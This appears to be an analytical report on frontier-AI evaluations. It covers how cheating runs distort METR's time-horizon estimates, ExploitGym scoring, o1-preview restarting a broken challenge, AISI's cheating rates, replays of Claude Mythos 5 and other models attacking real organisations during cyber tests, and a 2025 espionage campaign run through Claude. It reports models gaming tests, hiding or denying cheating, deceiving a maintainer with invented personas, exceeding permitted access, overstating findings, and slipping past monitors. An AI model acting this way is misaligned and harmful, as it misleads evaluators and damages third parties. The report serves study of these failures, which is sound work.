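Safety cases and capability ratings draw on test scores, which depend partly on how evaluators count runs in which the model cheated. Evaluators may credit the model with an ability it lacks if they count such a run as a success, or overlook the ability it used to cheat if they count the run as a failure. In June 2026, this choice changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold.

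### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it would complete half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable times for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve:

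*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's probability of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which *p* is one half. METR picks the values of *h* and β that best fit the results, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

"Half the time" is an average over tasks that can differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

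The estimate is least certain for the strongest models, because there are few long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those. METR warns on its page of current estimates that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. A handful of tasks can change the estimate even without cheating. In March, METR (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 when publicly available tasks were excluded, mainly because the model had done very well on a few machine-learning problems among them.

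### The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. METR normally re-scores confirmed cheating runs as failures. This made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, or 3 hours 50 minutes with the cheating runs counted as successes.

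The way cheating runs were scored made a large difference for Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in its simple loop scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to extract information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
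|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The first estimate is a long working day and the last is nearly seven 40-hour weeks. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work and fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed Sol below even the High level.

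METR based its judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This support is reasonable but fairly weak. One purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has broken the trend, so the trend can't settle the question. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

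### Why a few runs matter so much

The following results are invented. A model makes ten attempts at a task of each length.

| Task length | Solved as intended | Passed by cheating | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Fitting METR's curve to these runs, weighted equally, gives a horizon of 6.4 hours if the cheats count as failures, 12 hours if the evaluator leaves them out, and 90 hours if they count as successes. Only six of the 30 runs involve cheating, but five of them are on the longest task, where the model otherwise seldom succeeds.

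With the cheats counted as successes, the model passes 70% of its 16-hour runs, so its success rate never drops to 50% in the test. The 90-hour estimate comes from extending a shallow curve far past the longest task. If a reviewer rescored one of the five 16-hour cheats as a failure, the estimate would drop to about 30 hours.

Each scoring method rests on a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. An evaluator who counts cheating runs as failures assumes that the model would never have solved the task, and one who counts them as successes assumes that it always would have. An evaluator who leaves them out assumes that the model would have done as well as in its other runs of the same length. That overestimates its capability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the excluded runs would mostly have failed.

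OpenAI found some evidence of this pattern in its review of the Hugging Face incident. On ExploitGym, agents could become more likely to turn to forbidden methods as tasks got harder and as they used more reasoning tokens. This complicates elicitation because evaluators need large computing budgets to draw out a model's full ability, and those budgets also give the model more time to cheat.

An evaluator can publish the estimates from both extremes, as METR did, and honest performance should lie between them. When the estimates are as far apart as 11 and 270 hours, it would be better to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR had changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on when it enlarged its collection in January, but Sol evidently found other loopholes.

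### When a failed run shows more than a success

In the METR runs, the worry is mostly that cheating inflates a score. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has a strict rule to prevent this, but the rule can hide ability instead. The model must prove that its exploit works by capturing a "flag", a secret string that it can read only by running code it has no permission to run. An AI judge also reads the transcript, and the run counts as a success only if the attack used the flaw supplied with the task.

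| Model | Flags captured | Counted as successes | Flags captured another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 flags but by 37 successes, so the scoring rule also affects how the models compare. The judges seem fairly accurate. On 58 runs labelled by experts, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58 and one based on Claude agreed on 56. In both of its mistakes, the Claude judge credited an exploit of an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview, so that model's count of 157 may be slightly too high.

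Wang and colleagues have good reasons for the rule. Software often contains flaws that are easier to exploit than the intended one, and a model may remember a published flaw in an old version. Holding the flaw constant makes the comparison fairer and helps defenders judge how serious that flaw is.

But when Wang and colleagues read transcripts of the rejected runs, they found abilities that the scores left out. Most often, the agent noticed a more powerful flaw close to the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the program for a new one. An agent that does this has found a flaw and exploited it, which is more than the benchmark requires, but the run still counts as a failure. Such a failure can be more relevant than a success to OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which concerns unknown flaws.

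Not all 90 of GPT-5.5's rejected flags should be treated this way. Some of the flaws may have been easy or already public, and the models worked with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues restored the defences and repeated the tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved as intended, its successes fell from 120 to 21. Luck plays a part too. In *CyberGym* (2025), an earlier benchmark that asks agents to reproduce a particular flaw, agents sometimes triggered a different one by accident, which is weaker evidence of skill than finding one through a deliberate search.

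A model that looks up the answer also fails under ExploitGym's rule, but in this case the failing score isn't misleading. The run shows that the model can search, and provides very little evidence about whether it can build an exploit. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the cheating it found in the training behind the July incident involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, the record of earlier edits to its code.

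Other cheating takes skill. One agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the test setup to reach the hidden program and copied it exactly. Under pass/fail scoring, this counts the same as cheating with a web search. ExploitGym's score also leaves out what agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during its runs.

### A broken test in 2024

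OpenAI's *o1 system card* described a small example two years earlier, in September 2024. In a hacking challenge, o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, was supposed to attack software on another machine, but a bug had stopped that machine from starting. The model explored the test network, found a management service that a configuration mistake had left reachable, and tried to repair the challenge. When that failed, it started a new copy of the challenge in a way that displayed the flag.

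OpenAI considered this benign and typical of ordinary system administration. It also said it had elements of power seeking, since the model gathered extra resources when it could not otherwise reach its goal. The test systems stayed secure because OpenAI had not relied on the barrier the model bypassed.

OpenAI rated o1-preview Low in cybersecurity, and the episode gave little reason to change that. Using an exposed service does not require finding a new software flaw, and the final version of the model solved only 7.3% of professional-level challenges with 12 attempts at each. Still, during the run the model planned and changed course after a setback, and OpenAI said weakness in both had historically held AI back in offensive security. The score for that challenge could not have reflected either ability, since nobody could solve it as designed.

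OpenAI was also more lenient about shortcuts than ExploitGym is. When o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini solved a challenge, they usually used a method that the contest organisers had not foreseen, and OpenAI counted these solutions as successes. In one challenge, the model used a simple technique where the designers had expected an advanced one. A rule like ExploitGym's might have counted many of these solutions as failures, so readers can compare success rates from different tests only if they know how each test was scored.

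A second *o1 system card* (2024), published in December for the full o1 model, said that OpenAI did not see the same kind of cheating on its cyber tasks. This is some evidence about o1's propensity to cheat, but it doesn't show that o1 couldn't do what o1-preview had done.

### How common cheating has become

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked tried to cheat. AISI used an automated monitor to search transcripts of its cyber tests for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

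The AI news site The Decoder reported from AISI's chart that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These rates include failed attempts and are lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some attempts. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. The test matters too, since AISI caught GPT-5.4 slightly more often than Sol, although METR had found that Sol cheated the most on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect the rate.

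When asked whether they had cheated, models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often their written reasoning did not discuss the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

AISI's results suggest that people who rely on a model's written reasoning or confessions already miss some cheating, though a full record of the model's actions can still reveal it. This makes it less reassuring that OpenAI noticed and reported Sol's cheating and concealment. METR had found that reassuring because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch something worse. METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

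AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and it knows of no case in which cheating inflated those results. This review guards against overstating a model's capability, but does not by itself ensure that anyone records what a disqualified run revealed. For example, the model that was given an impossible task tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. The run did not measure the model's ability at the intended task, but it was evidence of how the model could behave when given an impossible one.

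### Recording the task and the shortcut separately

Evaluators can avoid both errors by keeping two records of each run. The score should cover only the intended task, so that cheating doesn't inflate it. A separate entry should describe the ability that the shortcut required, so that disqualifying the run doesn't discard the evidence of that ability.

| Run | Intended task | Ability the shortcut required |
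|---|---|---|
| An agent finds a published solution | Not completed | Searching the web |
| An ExploitGym agent abandons its assigned flaw and exploits another | Not completed | Finding and exploiting a flaw, with standard defences off |
| o1-preview restarts the broken challenge | Impossible as set | Exploring a network and administering a system |
| Sol extracts source code containing the answer | Not completed | Depends on how well METR had protected the code |

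The second entry needs enough detail for someone to compare it with a capability threshold: whether the flaw was already public, which defences were active, and how much help the model had from people or other agents. The relevant threshold may be one the test was not meant to assess. For example, a software task can produce evidence about cyber ability.

This takes work. METR says that running and checking a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and AISI worries that faster release schedules will leave outside evaluators less time to verify results. Software can do some of the searching. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool that searches its old transcripts for cheating, and evaluators could use a similar one to find shortcuts that took unusual skill.

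The record of shortcuts cannot serve as a second benchmark. Evaluators cannot calculate a success rate from it, because nobody chose those tasks in advance and nobody can say how many chances a model had to find a particular flaw. METR's figure of 11.3 hours, with its wide margin of error, would remain Sol's score for the software tasks, and evaluators would give the code that Sol hid in its submissions to the people rating its cyber ability.

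## Claude Mythos: unplanned actions in tests and their controlled replay

Investigators can't calculate a success rate from a single unplanned event, but they can replay it by rebuilding the situation and running the model in it many times. In September and October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published replays of incidents in which Claude models had attacked real people and companies during cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. Anthropic already knew the model was good at hacking, but its pre-release assessment had found it about as well behaved as its recent predecessors. The incidents cast doubt on that finding, which was about the model's propensity to misbehave rather than its capability.

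### How Anthropic rated the Mythos models

By April 2026, structured evaluations had shown that the Mythos models were unusually strong. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps on AISI's simulated corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a podcast episode about the system card, Wiblin (2026) thought that the model had arrived far ahead of schedule.

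Mythos 5 followed in June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. A small gap between two strong models can mean that they are similar or that the tests are nearly saturated. Within three months, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's tests, which left no room for higher scores.

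Anthropic used two levels for chemical and biological weapons. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and judged that the model had not reached CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic said the second judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

Its summary gives no equivalent rating for cybersecurity, so an unplanned attack by Mythos 5 couldn't contradict one in the way that critics thought the Hugging Face break-in contradicted OpenAI's. Anthropic dealt with cyber risk by restricting Mythos 5 to vetted partners that defend critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which has the same parameters plus classifiers that detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8.

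Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour to be roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of all its other earlier models. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, but also noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Planned tests of Mythos Preview had also been fairly reassuring. AISI found that it never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but couldn't rule out that it behaved well because it recognised the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

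### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September. By then, Anthropic had searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident happened in January, so the evidence had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

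All four happened in exercises that Irregular had built. The model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. As usual in such tests, the models ran without their cyber safeguards.

| Model | What it did | Evidence about ability | Evidence about propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
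| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository, then entered a security company's database | Pursued one plan across the live internet for most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions | Explained away signs that the systems were real |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, took user data and deleted records | Got into a live system after failing against the intended one | Recognised that the company was real but hardly ever questioned its permission |
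| An internal research model | Lost its target when the exercise shut down, then broke into neighbouring systems | Moved through several outside systems using access details it found | Decided that the internet was a replica, but stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke its own target, then took over an outside machine | Little, since it used a password left in a file | Tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command didn't work |

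These are modest demonstrations of hacking skill. In three of the four, the models relied largely on passwords or other access details they came across. Fifteen outside machines installed Mythos 5's package, but Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new software to inspect it. Mythos 5 did, however, operate for a long time among real services, including ones that try to keep automated users out, which the closed exercises had not shown it could do.

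Opus 4.7's run is another case in which a failing score leaves out a success. The model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the secret. It then found the real company and downloaded all the users' email addresses within 45 more actions. The speed probably reflects weak defences more than skilled hacking.

Anthropic changed its mind about propensity. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently attacked real systems in the belief that they were simulated. In September it concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The new evidence came mostly from experiments on the same transcripts.

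### The AISI incident

AISI's case differed in that the model's internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs on two simulated networks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual outgoing data, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour.

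In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

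AISI had never before seen a model aim this kind of deception at real people. The incident is strong evidence of propensity, because the model tried to deceive someone without being told to, but weaker evidence of ability, because the deception failed. However, AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on a person's vigilance.

Willison (2026) summed up the incident as AISI accidentally attacking other companies while testing models with the safety filters off. This emphasises the set-up, and AISI accepts that its choices contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also took unauthorised action in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The set-up also doesn't explain why such action occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs but 3% of Sol's. If the two models had been equally prone to it,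 the chance of Sol having at most one such run would have been about 2%. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't entirely, because some agents built on others' work.

### Replaying the attack

AISI (2026) published the results of its replays in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments and reported them in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

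Järviniemi and colleagues cut the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. Software summarised the earlier work, as it does on long runs, and each run restarted the model from that same point, with the same task and earlier work. A simulator without internet access returned realistic results for the model's actions for up to 50 turns.

The researchers varied the evidence that the maintainer was a real person. They first removed words such as "persona" and "sim", which the original summary had misleadingly applied to real people. They then added between 0 and 16 statements indicating, directly or indirectly, that the maintainer was real and had no connection to the test. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of evidence. Separately, they stopped at the same point and asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone and whether the rules allowed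 it.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. By the same reasoning as for repeated failures, 25 continuations in 25 runs put the true rate above 89% with 95% confidence. Some continuations may have only prepared an attack, so the rate of completed attacks could be lower.

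The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but it is much lower than before. Explicitly prohibiting the attack worked far better than giving the model facts from which it should have concluded not to attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.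 The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks. They had no access to the training data, so this explanation is tentative.

### What the replays added

Anthropic used a similar method on its own incidents, and the results show how a single observation can mislead. The internal research model had seemed comparatively responsible because it stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The original good behaviour was probably luck, although a model given many chances to stop might still have done so eventually.

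Replays can also separate causes that occur together in the original event. Opus 4.7 had identified the company it was attacking as real, but the transcript alone couldn't establish whether this affected its actions. When rerun from the original transcript, it took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a business record confirming that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and these actions mostly involved reading data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had failed to check whether it had permission, but it usually respected a clear refusal.

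Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise real systems. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of it to be probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly accepted such evidence as real in its written reasoning for only 1% of actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but failed in how it used it once it had a plan. Anthropic also paused the transcript and asked about real-world effects. The share of answers acknowledging them peaked at about 88% soon after the model chose its plan and had fallen almost to zero by the time it published the package.

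As in AISI's experiments, stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. When the model was about to commit to the plan, such evidence raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued towards the attack in about 45% of runs either way. However, a single blunt line stating that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. AISI's statements had been just as plain and had not stopped it.

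The position of the warning may explain this. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, before the model had committed to a course of action, whereas AISI's statements were part of a long summary of work already under way. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of the rules made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Testing the same warning in both positions in AISI's replay would settle whether position is the cause, but nobody has yet done this.

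Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

### Newer models in fresh scenarios

A model replayed from the middle of an attack may continue simply because its history already contains misbehaviour. When the model is newer than the one in the original incident, that history also comes from a different model. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore generated 100 new simulated scenarios with a hacking challenge, a stated target and a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

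| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Runs | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 500 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 200 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 500 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 500 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
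| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 500 | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mostly declined on principle, while GPT-5.5 mostly found the attack too difficult. A low rate of attack can therefore come from weak capability, and the rate may rise in a more able successor with the same inclinations. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because it filled its context window before the scenario ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

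AISI found that Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, with figures of 1% or less. Anthropic found a smaller improvement. In its own simulated version, the two newer models took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The studies used different scenarios and counted different actions, so none of these figures is a general rate of misconduct. In both studies, Mythos 5 was the worst of the Claude models tested, and this ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

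### When models recognise the replay

A model may attack during the replay because it realises that the surroundings are simulated and thinks nobody can get hurt, in which case the replay will overstate the danger. The replay will understate the danger if the model behaves well because it realises that somebody is testing its conduct.

Astra is the clearest example of the first problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Astra's attacks still broke the rules of the task, but its 32% rate is a poor guide to what it would do on the live internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the original incident for this reason.

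The second problem is that the researchers couldn't tell whether the newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, so if the runs were independent, the upper bound on its rate is about 1%. But if it recognised the test in 90% of runs and would have behaved well in those whatever its inclinations, only 30 runs would be informative, and the upper bound would be about 10%. The 90% figure is illustrative, but a clean result is much weaker evidence if the model can identify what the evaluator hopes to see.

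Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said this while attacking real people, so the statement is not a reliable sign that a model would behave differently elsewhere. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. The argument applies well to Mythos 5, whose replays reproduce something it had already done, but is less conclusive for Astra, which was right that it was in a simulation and had no comparable real incident on record.

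The AISI incident provides a rough check on the new scenarios for two models. On the live internet, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. In the scenarios, the models tried to deliver malicious code in 60% and 7% of runs, respectively. These rates are two to three times as high, even though they cover a narrower and more serious kind of action, perhaps because every scenario began with a record of failure. But the two models ranked in the same order, and the ratio between their rates was similar. Sol took unauthorised action in only one run on the live internet, so the agreement could be partly luck.

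## The 2025 espionage campaign found in Claude's customer traffic

Nobody had asked the model to attack a real person or company in the Mythos incidents, but some customers do request such attacks, and their results show what a model can do for people who want to cause harm. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for running Claude as a programming agent. Over the next ten days, it traced an operation against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's Foreign Ministry replied that Anthropic was making accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored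 Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

### How much of the work Claude did

Human operators chose the targets and built a scaffold that split each attack into small technical jobs for copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless on its own, and the operators told Claude they were testing defences for legitimate security firms. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit those weaknesses, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value.

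Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and said that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. For example, they approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, and they decided which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

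The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of activity, and did not say what it was a percentage of. If it was a share of requests, the human part would look tiny even if people made every important decision, because software can send several requests a second. The figure also covers only the attacks and leaves out the work of preparing the scaffold. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the scaffold the hardest part of the system. He also estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. This rough estimate is more useful than the percentage because it compares the attack with what people could have done on their own.

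### What the tests had shown

Anthropic did not name the model the attackers used. It detected the campaign before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so the activity it first noticed must have run on an older model, probably one from the Claude 4 family.

The table combines Anthropic's published results with those in Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, an outside assessment of the first two Claude 4 models. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and Anthropic used a slightly different subset each time.

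| Model | Hacking challenges | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 25 of 48 from Irregular, 22 of 39 from Cybench | Not tested |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 31 of 48 from Irregular, 22 of 39 from Cybench | Generally beat Sonnet 3.7 on three networks, using a scaffold built for attacks |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 18 of 35 from Cybench | No results given |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 76.5% of 37 from Cybench, with ten attempts at each | Captured valuable data on some networks but none on five others |

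Most of the challenges test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a web application. The Claude 4 models were good at many of these but weaker at operations across several machines. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 solved one of the four challenges of that kind. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) reported that Opus 4 had become much better at attacks with many steps, but struggled to keep to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles.

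The attackers' scaffold made up for that weakness. It kept a record of each attack, moved the attack from one phase to the next, and combined results from sessions spread over several days. The tests had therefore correctly identified a limit of the model.

About two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign, its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* drew a more reassuring conclusion. Anthropic had tested its models on nine simulated networks, and at least one model captured something valuable on four. Anthropic took every model's failure on the other five as a sign of a "critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to run mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish. Expert testers also thought the model could not do this.

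The campaign's results don't contradict the test scores. If the "handful" of successes was five, the attackers got into about one target in six, so they also failed far more often than they succeeded. But a group with thirty targets needs only a few successes, so the five failures in the tests gave little reason for reassurance.

Anthropic had also made the test harder for the model than its own account of the danger required. For Sonnet 4.5, it replaced the scaffold built for attacks with a command line and standard security tools, because models had improved. But it acknowledged in the same system card that a sophisticated group might benefit even if the model did only a small part of an attack. A test of that risk should include the kind of scaffold such a group would build.

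When Anthropic tested Claude models on a simulated network, Sonnet 3.5 stopped while still surveying the network if it had only standard tools, but got further with a custom toolkit that handled several steps for it. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with the standard tools alone. Attackers who organise a model's work well can therefore get results that would otherwise require a model at least one generation newer.

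Anthropic's testers had already allowed for attackers making repeated attempts. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reported that on CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of known flaws with one attempt and a $2 limit, and 66.7% with 30 attempts and no such limit, which cost about $45 per task. The tests had measured individual skills fairly well, with repetition, but not what those skills added up to when capable people coordinated them, which is the elicitation gap that the campaign exposed.

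### No threshold to count against

Anthropic had no cyber rating for the campaign to contradict, as was also the case later with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force since May, set capability thresholds only for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. It listed cyber operations among abilities that needed continued assessment and might require stronger safeguards. The entry covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", including novel zero-day attacks, complex malware and extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions.

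The campaign fits most of that description poorly. The attackers were stealing information, not destroying anything, and they relied mostly on common tools. They did organise intrusions on a large scale, so the last example arguably applied. But even if the campaign had fit perfectly, Anthropic would only have had to keep studying the problem.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* says the company ran only some of its cyber tests on Opus 4.1 because cyber ability had no formal threshold. Opus 4.1 was Anthropic's newest Opus model when the company detected the campaign.

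After disclosing the campaign, Anthropic used the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to defend the omission. Its policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it was unsure that a single cyberattack could cause that much. It added that the campaign and other recent misuse might force it to reconsider its assessments and safeguards. The reasoning is sound for one attack, but it leaves out the harm from many smaller ones, which Anthropic had listed among the cyber risks it was monitoring.

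The same event would have mattered for a rating under OpenAI's framework, because the High level for cybersecurity covers automated operations. Assessors could still have disagreed about whether an operation counted as automated if a person had to approve each major step.

### What the critics disputed

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology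 companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that other defenders had no way to tell whether they had been victims too.

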